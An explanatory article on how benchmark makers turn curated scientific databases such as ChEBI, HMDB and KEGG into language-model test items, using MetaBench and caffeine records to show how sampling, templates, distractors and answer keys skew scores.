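# Building AI benchmarks from scientific databases, and how average scores hide failures

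## Scientific databases and benchmark questions

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions, with correct answers and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. Each question, together with its correct answer and scoring rule, is an item. The answer key is the set of answers counted as correct, and a model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. In biology, chemistry and medicine, many benchmark makers take their items from curated databases instead of writing them by hand. These databases are structured collections of scientific facts that specialists check and maintain, and a short program can turn one into thousands of items.

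Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used sources of this kind to build *MetaBench*, a set of about 8,000 items on metabolomics, the study of the small molecules (metabolites) that living things make and break down. One item is about where in the body acetylcholine occurs, with the options bone marrow, adrenal cortex, vitreous humor and neuron. The correct answer, or key, is neuron, and the wrong options are called distractors. Scoring is by exact match, so only the right letter earns the point. A model that guesses at random will get about a quarter of such four-option items right.

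Another question in the same benchmark has no answer options. It gives the code for a molecule in one database, HMDB0010090, and the model must give the code for the same molecule in another database. The correct answer is C00626, and a code that is one digit off gets no credit. These codes are called identifiers. The task is called identifier grounding, which means giving the correct identifier for a named thing or translating an identifier from one database to another.

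General science exams barely test the ability to match a molecule's codes across databases. MedQA, a widely used benchmark, consists of questions from medical licensing exams, which test knowledge that every candidate should have memorized. Doctors aren't expected to know that HMDB0010090 and C00626 are codes for the same molecule, but metabolomics researchers routinely need to make such matches. A researcher who has a few hundred measured molecules listed under one database's codes needs another database's codes to use its pathway maps, and a wrong code puts a different molecule on the map.

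Lu and colleagues argue that a high MedQA score is no evidence of reliability at identifier grounding. They did not compare the two directly, and "no evidence" may be a little strong, since better models tend to be better at many things. But their results show that two scores in the same field can differ widely. In 2025, they tested 25 models without tools and with extended reasoning switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on both multiple-choice questions about metabolites (60.94%) and identifier grounding (0.87%). A general exam might have picked out the best model without showing that it could not ground identifiers.

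### What a database holds: the record for caffeine

A record is one entry in a database, for example one molecule or one gene, with its fields and their values. The table below compares two records for caffeine. One is from ChEBI (Chemical Entities of Biological Interest), which the European Bioinformatics Institute runs, and the other is *Caffeine* (2006) from the Human Metabolome Database (HMDB).

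| Field | ChEBI | HMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Name | caffeine | Caffeine |
| Formula | C8H10N4O2 | C8H10N4O2 |
| Average mass | 194.194 | 194.1906 |
| SMILES | `Cn1c(=O)c2c(ncn2C)n(C)c1=O` | `CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C)C(=O)N2C` |
| InChIKey | RYYVLZVUVIJVGH-UHFFFAOYSA-N | RYYVLZVUVIJVGH-UHFFFAOYSA-N |
| Class | trimethylxanthine; purine alkaloid | xanthines |
| Own identifier | CHEBI:27732 | HMDB0001847 |
| Identifier in the other database | HMDB0001847 | 27732 |
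| KEGG identifier | C07481 | C07481 |

SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text. Letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose a side branch, an equals sign is a double bond, and matching digits mark the two atoms that close a ring. The same molecule can have many correct SMILES strings, because the writer may start from any atom. The two strings in the table differ, and PubChemLite's *Caffeine* record has a third. All three records have the same InChIKey, a 27-character code that software computes from the structure, so comparing InChIKeys is a good way to check that records describe the same molecule.

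The identifiers agree too. ChEBI and HMDB link to each other and to the same entry in KEGG, a Japanese database. MetaNetX, a separate resource that reconciles such codes, pairs CHEBI:27732 with the same InChIKey. The classes and masses match less closely. "Trimethylxanthine" and "xanthines" are both right, at different levels of detail, and the masses first differ in the third decimal place. A person would ignore either difference, but an exact-match rule would mark one of the two values wrong.

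There are a great many databases of this sort. Rigden and Fernández (2025), in *The 2026 Nucleic Acids Research database issue*, put the number in that journal's online collection at 2,173. These are the ones that matter most for what follows:

- ChEBI records small molecules of biological interest, with their structures, names, classes and roles.
- PubChem records chemicals in general, in linked databases of submitted substances, of the unique structures among them, and of results from biological tests, as the review *Navigating through toxicological data* describes.
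- KEGG (Kyoto Encyclopedia of Genes and Genomes) records genes, compounds and reactions, and the pathway maps that connect them, for many species.
- Reactome records human biology reaction by reaction. Its version of September 2025 has 16,002 reactions involving 11,630 gene products, according to *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026*.
- HMDB records metabolites in the human body, including where they occur, at what concentrations, and in which diseases.
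- NCBI Gene, from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, records genes of many species, with their symbols, positions in the genome and identifiers.
- Gene Ontology records what gene products do, in which biological processes, and in which parts of the cell.
- Disease Ontology records human diseases as a hierarchy, with links to other medical vocabularies.
- RxNorm, from the US National Library of Medicine, records standard names and codes for medicines by ingredient, strength and dose form.

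### Tables, pathways and ontologies

Much of a record is a table of facts. A question about caffeine's formula, for example, can be answered from one field of one record.

A pathway is a network of reactions in which the product of one reaction is the starting material of another. HMDB's description of caffeine contains a small one. In the liver, an enzyme called CYP1A2 removes a methyl group from caffeine, which gives paraxanthine. The same enzyme can remove another methyl group to give 1-methylxanthine, which xanthine oxidase can turn into 1-methyluric acid. Paraxanthine can also be turned into 1,7-dimethyluric acid by the enzyme CYP2A6, or enter a separate branch through the enzyme NAT2. If a drug blocks xanthine oxidase, production of 1-methyluric acid by this route stops, but the routes through CYP2A6 and NAT2 stay open. No single database field contains that answer, so finding it requires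 tracing the reactions.

KEGG links its tables to its pathways. For example, the pathway field in KEGG's *Theophylline*, the record for a compound with one fewer methyl group than caffeine, links to the map of caffeine metabolism. KEGG also has versions of this map for single species, such as *Caffeine metabolism* for the cacao tree. Reactome's curators focus their manual work on humans. A question about a pathway therefore often needs to name the species, because otherwise more than one answer may be right.

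An ontology is a formal hierarchy of classes and relations that a computer can reason over. ChEBI is both an ontology and a table. Its caffeine record has an "is a" relation to purine alkaloid, and since purine alkaloids are alkaloids, a program can conclude that caffeine is an alkaloid even if nobody entered that fact. Other relations support different conclusions. For example, sodium caffeine benzoate "has part" caffeine, and a program that treated "has part" like "is a" would wrongly classify the compound as a kind of caffeine.

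The database software enforces some of this logic. *ChEBI* (Malik, Arsalan and colleagues, 2025) describes checks that require every entry to have at least one "is a" relation and that reject duplicate relations. If a curator enters molecule A as a tautomer of molecule B (the same atoms, with a hydrogen in a different place), B must also be a tautomer of A.

### Why benchmark makers use databases

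Scientific databases are attractive sources of benchmark questions mainly because curators have already checked many of the answers. When a scientist requests a new ChEBI entry for a molecule, an expert curator draws the structure, places it in the ontology, and adds names, links and literature. Benchmark makers get this expensive work for free. Malik and colleagues report that the ChEBI team has fully curated 61,961 of the database's 201,471 entries, or about 31%. A benchmark maker who wants checked answers should use only those entries.

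Databases can also supply far more questions than a panel of experts could write by hand. Lu and colleagues wrote question templates for 26 attributes, such as a molecule's class or its formula, and filled them from the databases to get 2,500 multiple-choice items. For identifier grounding, they drew 1,000 items from a table of 130,005 entries, which is enough for 130 tests of that size with no entry in common.

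Databases also reach well beyond what textbooks cover. Most molecules belong to the long tail, the many records about which little has been published. Caffeine is an exception, with 31,835 references in PubChemLite. In HMDB, low identifier numbers tend to go to molecules that were discovered early and studied well, so Lu and colleagues used the numbers to sort the records into strata, groups whose records share a property such as how well studied they are. Molecules with numbers below 100 had about 237 recorded attributes each, and those above 100,000 had about 63. Exam questions rarely allow such a comparison, because exam writers have little reason to ask about obscure molecules.

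Updates are repeatable as well. ChEBI issues its files every month and labels each release, so a benchmark maker can run the same program on a newer release, and others can rebuild the old test from the old release. New findings still reach databases late. *Application of Large Language Models for Annotating Genes into Reactome Pathways* describes Reactome's manual curation as slow, laborious and increasingly hard to keep up to date with the literature. Some databases also disappear. Rigden and Fernández removed 319 dead addresses from their collection in one year.

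The method has drawbacks. It favors facts that fit in a database field and are easy to look up over skills such as judging whether an experiment was any good. The source may also be wrong. HMDB, for example, lists propoxyphene, an opioid painkiller, as a synonym of caffeine. And the model may have seen the answers in training. *A survey on large language models in biology and chemistry* (Ashyrmamatov, Gwak and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers train scientific models partly on molecular databases. A model's exposure to benchmark items or their answers before or during the test is called contamination, and it can inflate the model's score. One defense is a held-out set, which the benchmark's makers keep private so that nobody can train a model on it.

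### Recall, reasoning and lookup

The same database fact can test quite different abilities, depending on what the model has in front of it.

A model given only the question must recall the fact. Lu and colleagues gave 11 models the HMDB identifier HMDB0004148 and asked for the matching KEGG identifier. None gave the correct answer, C13691, and several gave plausible-looking codes such as C00092. Lu and colleagues suggest that identifiers are rare in training text and that models split them into arbitrary fragments. Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers did not test either one separately.

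A benchmark can instead supply the facts and test what the model does with them. For one task, Lu and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 write sentences that each expressed one database fact, such as that platelets contain the compound inosine. The model under test had to return the fact in structured form (inosine, tissue location, platelet). DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest, at 73.81%, but it may have had an advantage because it had written the sentences. The task is closer to careful reading than to reasoning, the category Lu and colleagues put it in.

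*BIOME-Bench* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task. The model receives a pathway and a list of molecules that changed in an experiment, and must explain the mechanism that links them, without looking anything up. It must recall many of the facts that connect the molecules, so a poor explanation could be a failure of reasoning or of recall.

Finally, if the model has tools, the question tests whether it can find the fact. With web search, all five systems that Lu and colleagues tried on HMDB0004148 found C13691. Over the whole grounding task, search raised accuracy from under 1% to between 20.30% and 40.93%, depending on the model, which is a large gain but still a poor result. A model with search can fail to find a page that links the two databases, or it can choose a salt or a mirror-image form of the right molecule. A program that read the row from the table behind the answer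 key would have scored 100%. The web search results are therefore weak evidence of how the same models would do with direct access to the database, where they would mostly need to send the right query and copy the result.

GPT-5 scored 0.47% at grounding from memory, 40.93% at grounding with web search, and 72.39% at extracting facts from a supplied sentence. Web search is the only difference between the two grounding conditions. Extraction differs from them in both the help given and the task itself, which covers items such as diseases and tissues. Someone choosing a model for a laboratory would need to know which of these conditions matches the laboratory's setup.

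A capability score is a score on one kind of task, reported separately. An aggregate score combines the scores on several kinds of task into one number. In MetaBench, the aggregate score is the unweighted mean of five capability scores, with grounding measured without search. GPT-5's aggregate score is 59.92.

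## Turning database records into questions

Benchmark makers usually turn a database into a test in seven steps. They choose the capabilities to test, choose database fields, sample records, join records from different databases, write question templates, generate the items, and have experts check a sample of them. MetaBench, from October 2025, is a convenient example because Lu and colleagues published their templates, their instructions to the models, and examples of every kind of item.

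### Choosing capabilities

The first step starts from the work that researchers in a field actually do. It ends with a list of capabilities and a kind of task for each. Lu and colleagues chose five:

| Capability | Source | Items | The model receives | The model must return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | HMDB and KEGG | 2,500 | a question about one field, with four options | a letter |
| Understanding | PathBank | 1,264 | the name of a pathway | a description of it |
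| Grounding | a mapping table | 1,000 | an identifier or a name | the matching identifier or name |
| Reasoning | MetaKG | 1,200 | a sentence that expresses one fact | the fact in structured form |
| Research | MetaboLights | 2,125 | the title of a study | a description of the study |

PathBank is a database of pathway diagrams with written descriptions, and MetaboLights is a public archive of metabolomics experiments. MetaKG is a knowledge graph, or network of facts, merged from several databases.

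A common mistake is to pick a task that doesn't test the capability it is named after. In one of MetaBench's research items, the model receives the title of a study of fatty liver in chickens and must write the study's description. The reference description mentions 705 adult hens, but the title doesn't include that number, so a model that hasn't memorized the study must either leave it out or make one up. The task measures how well a model can imitate a study description, which is a different skill from planning a study or interpreting its results.

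### Choosing fields

The next step is to use the list of capabilities to choose a short list of database fields to ask about. MetaBench's 26 fields for the knowledge task include molecular weight, diseases, tissues and enzymes. Lu and colleagues report 100 questions for each field, which would make 2,600 rather than the stated 2,500. The smaller number fits their overall count of about 8,100 items better, so perhaps one field was dropped.

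Every field has 100 questions, so a molecule's InChIKey counts as much toward the knowledge score as the diseases linked to it. Several of the 26 fields are identifiers, so part of the knowledge score measures grounding in multiple-choice form. For example, in a question about which pathway is associated with C15976, the four answer choices are all codes that begin with SMP.

Some database fields contain predictions. HMDB lists caffeine's location in the cell as the cytoplasm, but labels this a prediction from logP, a measure of how a substance divides between an oily liquid and water. Cell location is one of MetaBench's 26 fields. A benchmark maker who wants observed facts should filter out predicted values before writing questions.

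Other fields hold too many values for a simple question. ChEBI lists 34 roles for caffeine, from central nervous system stimulant to antipsoriatic (a drug for the skin disease psoriasis), so the question "What is the role of caffeine?" has at least 34 right answers. Most people would give only one or two.

One solution is to let the number of recorded values decide the format of the question. Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SciHorizon-Gene*, applied this rule to more than 190,000 human genes and generated over 540,000 questions:

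| Values recorded for the field | Format | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | Single answer | the chromosome a gene is on |
| Several | Multiple answers | the proteins related to a gene |
| Free text | Open question | a summary of what a gene does |
| None | "No right answer" | a synonym, for a gene with none on record |

Huang and colleagues write the number of values for free text as infinite because there is no fixed list of correct wordings. In the last row, they use empty fields, which most benchmark makers skip, to test whether a model will invent an answer.

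Excluding a molecule's own values from the distractors is easy to automate and prevents some bad items. Every knowledge item in MetaBench marks one option as correct, however many values the field holds. HMDB lists five tissues for caffeine, including liver and kidney. If a program picks liver as the answer and then draws kidney as a distractor, the item has two correct options. Lu and colleagues drew distractors from other values of the same field, but they do not say whether they excluded the molecule's own values.

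The rule can fail because it depends on what curators have entered so far. If a gene has three known synonyms but the database lists only one, the rule produces a single-answer question, and a model that gives either of the other two is marked wrong.

### Sampling records

Few teams can afford to run every model on every record, so they choose a sample of records to ask about from those in which the chosen fields have values. Three sampling methods are common. Uniform sampling gives every record the same chance. Sampling by fame favors well-known records, for example those with the most publications. Sampling by stratum divides the records into groups and takes a set number from each.

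The choice of records can change the score a lot. Lu and colleagues tested GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 200 multiple-choice questions in each of five ranges of HMDB numbers. Molecules with low numbers tend to be well studied. Without tools, the model's accuracy fell from 63.5% in the lowest range to 40.0% in the highest.

Suppose a database has 220,000 records, numbered without gaps, and the model's accuracy in each range matches what Lu and colleagues measured. The table shows where the items in a 1,000-item test would come from under each method. To sample by fame, the benchmark maker takes the 1,000 records with the lowest numbers.

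| Record number | Records (invented) | Accuracy (measured) | Items, uniform | Items, by fame | Items, by stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 100 | 63.5% | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 900 | 58.0% | 4 | 900 | 200 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 50.5% | 41 | 0 | 200 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 90,000 | 47.7% | 409 | 0 | 200 |
| Above 100,000 | 120,000 | 40.0% | 546 | 0 | 200 |
| **Expected score** | | | **43.7%** | **58.6%** | **51.9%** |

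The same model would score 43.7% or 58.6% on the same database, depending on how the benchmark maker drew the sample. Both scores are valid, but the first estimates accuracy on a molecule picked at random from the database, and the second on a famous one. A laboratory that mostly measures common molecules such as glucose would care more about the second.

Sampling by stratum is usually the best choice because it allows estimates of accuracy both within each group and across the whole database. The 51.9% average means little by itself, since few laboratories work on an equal mix of the five groups. But multiplying each group's accuracy by its share of the database and adding the results gives the database-wide figure of 43.7%. The uniform sample has only four items from the 1,000 best-known molecules, too few to estimate accuracy for that group.

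With 200 items per stratum, the margin of error on each accuracy is about 7 percentage points either way. The drop from 50.5% to 47.7% could therefore easily be chance, but the drop from 63.5% to 40.0% is unlikely to be. The strata may also differ in more than fame. Obscure molecules have fewer fields with values, so the questions about them may concern different fields, and some fields are harder than others. Asking about the same fields in every stratum would remove this difference.

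Even a uniform draw can favor well-studied records. A question about tissues requires a record that lists a tissue, and curators have filled in that field mostly for molecules that have been studied. Questions about genes can instead favor little-studied records. Huang and colleagues count genes as little studied if their names begin with LOC, a prefix for predicted genes without a standard symbol. These genes account for 68% (290,370 of 427,046) of the questions they wrote to compare well-studied with little-studied genes. For the tests, they chose 2,710 questions that cover every type of task, so their overall scores do not reflect performance on a typical gene in the database.

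### Joining databases

Joining combines records from two or more databases into one record per molecule or gene, or into a table that shows which identifiers refer to the same one. Huang and colleagues merged gene records from NCBI Gene with functions from Gene Ontology and abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. For their grounding task, Lu and colleagues used a table that other researchers had joined, and balanced their sample across the types of translation, such as KEGG to HMDB or name to ChEBI.

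Names are a poor basis for matching records across databases. PubChem lists nearly 250 synonyms for the amino acid L-tryptophan. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis of 11 biochemical databases in which 1.7% of the names in HMDB pointed to more than one identifier, compared with 13.3% in KEGG and 14.8% in ChEBI. When the analysts matched pairs of databases by name, the share of inconsistent matches ranged from 0% to 81.2%. Matching through the databases' own cross-references was no more reliable, with a range of 0% to 83%.

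Even for a well-documented molecule like caffeine, a join between databases can fail in two ways. First, ChEBI links caffeine to two KEGG identifiers, C07481 in the compound collection and D00528 in the drug collection, so a question that asks for "the KEGG identifier" needs to name the collection or accept both. Second, MetaNetX groups ordinary caffeine with caffeine-D3, a labeled version with three hydrogen atoms replaced by deuterium, a heavier isotope. This hardly matters for a question about what caffeine does in the body, but it matters for one about mass, because the two differ by about three atomic mass units. Chemists use such labeled molecules because a mass spectrometer can distinguish them from the ordinary ones.

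### Writing templates

A template is a question with a gap in it, such as "What is the taxonomy class of {subject}?" The benchmark maker writes one template for each database field, and a program fills the gap with a molecule's name. Each of Lu and colleagues' 26 templates produces about 100 questions, so a mistake in one template affects all of them.

Vague wording is one source of mistakes. In HMDB's classification, "class" is the name of a particular level, and caffeine's entry at that level is imidazopyrimidines. A chemist asked for caffeine's class would more likely answer "xanthines", which HMDB lists further down as caffeine's direct parent. The template doesn't mention levels, so someone who knows the chemistry can be marked wrong for not knowing how HMDB labels its hierarchy.

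The template "Which enzyme is associated with {subject}?" doesn't specify a species, though the answer can depend on it. KEGG's human map of caffeine metabolism includes CYP1A2, but its tea plant map doesn't. Most of the genes listed on the tea plant map carry the code 2.1.1.160, for an enzyme that makes caffeine instead of breaking it down.

A template can also give the answer away. In an example from their instructions to the models, Lu and colleagues ask for the taxonomy class of prostaglandin E1. The options are "prostaglandins and related compounds", phenylpyrazoles, furanones and azolines. Answering requires no knowledge of chemistry, since the correct option contains the word "prostaglandin". An item about 2-hydroxyestrone is only a little harder, because the molecule's name and the correct class, "estrane steroids", share the letters "estr".

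Other fields can also give away the answer. HMDB's description of caffeine begins with the word "caffeine", so if a question asked for the right description, the correct option would start with the compound's name. HMDB's synonyms for caffeine include "anhydrous caffeine", and KEGG's pathway for it is called "caffeine metabolism".

Such leaks distort comparisons between strata, because well-known records tend to have more informative names. The gene symbol CYP1A2, for example, almost spells out the full name, "cytochrome P450 family 1 subfamily A member 2", while a symbol made of LOC and a number gives no such hint. Huang and colleagues point out that their models' higher scores on well-studied genes may come partly from the names and partly from the amount of literature about those genes, but the scores alone can't separate the two effects.

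A short program can test for leaks by always choosing the option that shares the longest run of letters with the question. On four-option items without leaks, it should get about 25% right. If it gets 50%, the benchmark maker should rewrite the template or choose distractors that also share letters with the question. Replacing the molecule's name with its SMILES string also removes the hint, but the question then tests a different capability, because the model has to read a structure.

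### Generating the items

A program then puts the sampled records into the templates to produce a file of questions with answers. Any broken values left in the records end up in the questions. For *SciKnowEval*, a benchmark of about 70,000 science questions, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) first used chemistry software to remove SMILES strings from PubChem that did not describe a possible molecule. They then wrote several templates for the same kind of record to get multiple-choice, true/false and short-answer questions.

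Templates produce stiff, repetitive sentences, so some benchmark makers have a language model do the writing. For MetaBench's reasoning items, Lu and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.1 to be creative and vary the phrasing of each fact.

DeepSeek-V3.1's creativity in turning facts into statements introduced claims that were not in the database. One fact links propionylcarnitine to missing teeth through the relation "has_disease", which records only an association. The model wrote that a deficiency in propionylcarnitine can contribute to missing teeth, but the original fact mentions neither a deficiency nor a causal role. In other examples, the model turned the same relation into claims about a biomarker for intestinal failure and a link to the onset of epilepsy.

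These additions do little harm to scoring, because the model under test only has to return the two linked things and the relation. But Lu and colleagues also suggest using their method to make training data, and a model trained on such sentences could learn medical claims that no curator made.

Free rewriting can also remove the words that the answer key requires. For example, one rewritten sentence contains "afflictions impacting the nervous system", but the key is "nervous system disorders". A model that copies the phrase from the sentence gets no credit under exact matching.

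Finally, the instructions sent with each question need to be checked for test questions. Lu and colleagues include the acetylcholine question and its answer in the instructions for the knowledge task, and also list it among their sample items. If the question stayed in the test, it could change a score by at most 0.04 percentage points. The effect would be larger with a smaller benchmark or more examples in the instructions.

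### Five items from one record

The table below turns caffeine's record into five items of different kinds. All the answers come from HMDB.

| Item | Answer key | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| What is the chemical formula of caffeine? (four options) | C8H10N4O2 | recall of a single fact |
| What is the HMDB identifier of CHEBI:27732? | HMDB0001847 | identifier grounding |
| Which tissues contain caffeine? Name all of them. | epidermis, kidney, liver, placenta, prostate | completeness of recall |
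| Caffeine is 1,3,7-trimethylxanthine. An enzyme removes the methyl group at position 3. What is the product? | 1,7-dimethylxanthine (paraxanthine) | reasoning from supplied facts |
| What is caffeine's code in the Protein Data Bank? | no right answer | declining to answer when there is no answer |

The first two items are sound, although caffeine is so well known that getting its formula right is weak evidence of how a model would do on other molecules.

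The third item has a bad answer key. HMDB's tissue field for caffeine doesn't include the brain, but according to the description in the same record, caffeine reaches all tissues, including the brain. A model that answered "brain" would lose credit for a true statement. The item would be fairer if it asked which tissues HMDB lists, but it would then test memory of a database more than knowledge of the body.

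The fourth question can be solved without any biochemistry. The numbers in the name give the positions of the three methyl groups, so removing the one at position 3 leaves those at 1 and 7. The question contains everything the model needs, so it is a reasonable test of reasoning. "What does CYP1A2 turn caffeine into?" would instead require the model to recall the reaction, and a wrong answer would point to missing knowledge.

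The fifth is wrong. The Protein Data Bank is an archive of protein structures that also has codes for the small molecules found in them. HMDB lists this code as "Not Available", so under Huang and colleagues' rule the correct response would be "no right answer". But ChEBI lists the code as CFF, so a model that knew it would be marked as having made it up. Joining the two databases before generating the items would have prevented the mistake, which is a good reason to join them first whenever empty fields become questions.

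### Having experts check a sample

In the last step, specialists read some of the finished items and mark the bad ones. Their review should produce an estimated error rate and a list of templates to repair.

Feng and colleagues had two experts review about 5% of their generated questions. A language model then summarized the kinds of failure the experts found, and the team used the summary to screen the whole set for similar failures. The team worried less about questions built from databases than about those a language model had written from papers and textbooks.

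Lu and colleagues don't describe any expert check of MetaBench's items. Curation of the source databases doesn't replace such a check, because many of the faults above arise after curation. For example, HMDB's curators never saw the question about prostaglandin E1 or the sentence about missing teeth.

A small check gives only a rough error rate. If experts read 50 randomly chosen items and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be almost 6%, or about 145 bad items in a set of 2,500. Because errors cluster by template, reading ten items from each of 26 templates (260 in total) would catch most systematic faults. Fifty items drawn at random would include about two per template on average, and might miss some templates altogether.

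### Selecting existing questions with an ontology

Some benchmark makers write no new questions and use a database only to organize existing ones. In *SciCustom*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes a description of a subject, such as "technical chemistry", and assembles a 100-question test on it from a pool of about two million question–answer pairs.

The system relies on a large ontology that combines several existing ones. Gu and colleagues had a language model go through the ontology from the top and pick concepts about as broad as a textbook chapter. "Anatomical entity" was suitable, for example, while "b-lymphocyte" was too narrow. This gave 641 units of knowledge, plus one for non-scientific questions. They trained a small model to tag every question in the pool with the units it involves. On 1,000 artificial test questions, its tags scored between 75% and 79%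 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong tags.

When a user asks for a test, three large models rank the units by relevance, and the system keeps the top ten. It then sorts the tagged questions by number of matching units, from most to fewest, and uses a binary search to find where to cut off the list. At each step, the three models vote on whether the middle question is relevant. If the majority vote is yes, the search continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. For 200,000 questions, this takes about 18 votes. From the questions above the cutoff, the system picks 100 with about the same spread of difficulty and readability as the whole group. A language model then writes wrong answer options to make them multiple-choice.

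Gu and colleagues evaluated such tests by using them to rank ten language models and comparing the rankings with those from expert-written benchmarks in 11 subjects. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The correlations for their tests ranged from 0.42 to 0.89, and were higher than those for every alternative they tried in 10 of the 11 subjects. In technical chemistry, the correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.03 for GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of hard science questions.

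These results are promising but noisy. With only ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 could plausibly be due to chance, and five of the 11 correlations are below that. The expert benchmarks are also imperfect. The one for technical chemistry has just 40 questions, and in materials science, the correlation between two expert benchmarks was only 0.31.

Choosing the most relevant questions made the tests worse. When Gu and colleagues took the first 100 relevant questions from the sorted list, the correlation for nutrition fell from 0.78 to 0.31, and it also fell in the other four health subjects. They suspect that the questions at the top are textbook facts that were in nearly all models' training data, so nearly all models answer them correctly and the test can't rank the models. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the general problem with sampling by fame.

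Three master's students also checked 50 of the chemistry questions and judged 92% to be correct and 70% to be relevant to the requested subject. With a sample this small, the true share of correct questions could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. A user who wants to rank models might accept these flaws. Someone who wants to know how much technical chemistry a model has mastered should read the 100 questions first, which would take an expert an afternoon.

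## Wrong options and the scoring of answers

After creating a question and its correct answer, the benchmark maker has to choose the wrong options, for multiple-choice questions, and a rule for scoring replies. Either choice can change the same model's score by ten points or more.

### Random values and sibling classes

The easiest distractors to generate are random values of the same field from other records, which Lu and colleagues used for MetaBench's multiple-choice items. They have the right format, so a model can't rule out an option because it names a tissue when the answer should be a disease. But most are far from the right answer. Suppose an item is about caffeine's molecular weight, and the program draws 46, 885 and 1,466 as distractors next to 194. A model can choose correctly using only the fact that caffeine is a fairly small molecule, though bigger than alcohol. The item doesn't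 test whether the model can distinguish caffeine from theophylline, which has a molecular weight of 180.

Wrong options are harder to rule out when they are sibling classes, which share a parent with the right answer in an ontology. If the question asks for the class of caffeine and the right answer is "purine alkaloid", the other options might be "indole alkaloid" and "isoquinoline alkaloid". Knowing that caffeine is an alkaloid doesn't help here, so the question tests whether the model knows which kind of alkaloid it is.

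A sibling class may also be a correct answer, because a molecule can belong to two classes with the same parent unless curators have declared them disjoint, meaning that nothing can belong to both. Ancestors are worse as wrong options, because every purine alkaloid is also an alkaloid. Vaidya, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI*, point out that OntoURL, a 2025 benchmark with 57,303 multiple-choice questions, takes distractors from both siblings and ancestors without formally checking that they are wrong.

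### Distractors from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph can supply wrong options that fit the details of a particular question. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) replaced only the wrong options in six sets of medical questions. The graph they used, PrimeKG, combines 20 biomedical resources and has about four million links between things such as diseases, drugs, genes and symptoms.

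The language model DeepSeek-V3 first lists the medical terms in the question and its right answer, and a program finds each term in the graph. The program then walks outward from the question's terms. At each step, it skips anything that matches the right answer and keeps the few neighbors closest in meaning to the question and answer together. This produces chains of medical associations that start from the patient's details and end somewhere other than the right answer. DeepSeek-V3 reads the chains and writes three wrong options, though it may ignore the chains if they don't help.

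The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the six sets and three runs, for models that Yang and colleagues tested in 2025.

| Model | Original options | Options by DeepSeek-V3 alone | Options by DeepSeek-V3 with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.53 | 64.25 | 61.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.02 | 59.02 | 56.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.04 | 55.81 | 53.61 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.18 | 54.16 | 49.56 |
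| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.02 | 50.99 | 45.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.75 | 41.34 | 36.43 |

Every model lost between 10 and 12 points. For DeepSeek-V3 and the Gemini models, most of the loss came from having a language model write the options, and using the graph added only two or three points to the loss. On MedQA, the options written without the graph were harder for five of the six models.

A lower score doesn't prove that the new questions are better, because accuracy falls when a distractor is more tempting but also when it is correct. The instructions to DeepSeek-V3 forbid options that are even partly correct, but Yang and colleagues report no check by clinicians. One sample question in their instructions describes a man with high blood pressure and a murmur that suggests a leaking aortic valve, and asks for another possible finding. The intended answer is a murmur over the femoral artery. Head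 bobbing is also a known sign of a leaking aortic valve, so a walk that ended at head bobbing would have produced a second correct answer.

On MedXpertQA, the hardest of the six sets, the new options raised the scores of all six models. DeepSeek-V3's score, for example, rose from 21.73% to 30.09%. Yang and colleagues suggest that language models may not understand such difficult material well enough to write good distractors for it.

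### Distractors checked by a logical reasoner

Vaidya and colleagues built a pipeline that checks each distractor with a reasoner, a program that works out what follows from an ontology's statements. The pipeline starts from axioms (statements the ontology takes as true) that describe a class. For example, PMDco, an ontology for materials science, has an axiom about grain boundaries, the surfaces where differently tilted crystals in a metal meet. Under this axiom, a grain boundary has exactly two members, each a crystal with some angle of misalignment.

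The pipeline alters one part of this description at a time. It may change the number, loosen "exactly two" to "some", or replace "crystal" with a parent class, a child class, a sibling or a class that the ontology declares disjoint from it. The reasoner then runs four checks on each altered description:

1. Is it true of every grain boundary?
2. Is it impossible for a grain boundary to fit it?
3. Does everything that fits the original description fit the altered one?
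4. Does everything that fits the altered description fit the original one?

The answers sort the candidate into one of six categories. A dash marks a check that doesn't affect the result.

| Category | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 | Example | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | no | yes | – | – | exactly three crystals | kept |
| Not entailed | no | no | – | – | exactly two alloy crystals | kept |
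| Weakening | yes | – | yes | no | some crystal | kept |
| Incomparable | yes | – | no | no | part of a polycrystal | kept |
| Stricter | yes | – | no | yes | exactly two crystals, and part of a polycrystal | discarded |
| Equivalent | yes | – | yes | yes | the original in other words | discarded |

The two polycrystal examples assume that the ontology also describes every grain boundary as part of a polycrystal, a solid made of many crystals. The pipeline discards stricter and equivalent candidates because they would be as correct as the key. It keeps "exactly two alloy crystals" because an alloy crystal is only one kind of crystal. A grain boundary can lie between two of them, but the ontology doesn't require it to.

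The finished item asks which option best describes a grain boundary. The options are the original description, one with the wrong number, one with "some crystal" and one with alloy crystals. A language model writes the question with a list of banned words, including "exactly", "crystal" and "angle". The list should prevent most leaks like the one that spoiled the prostaglandin question.

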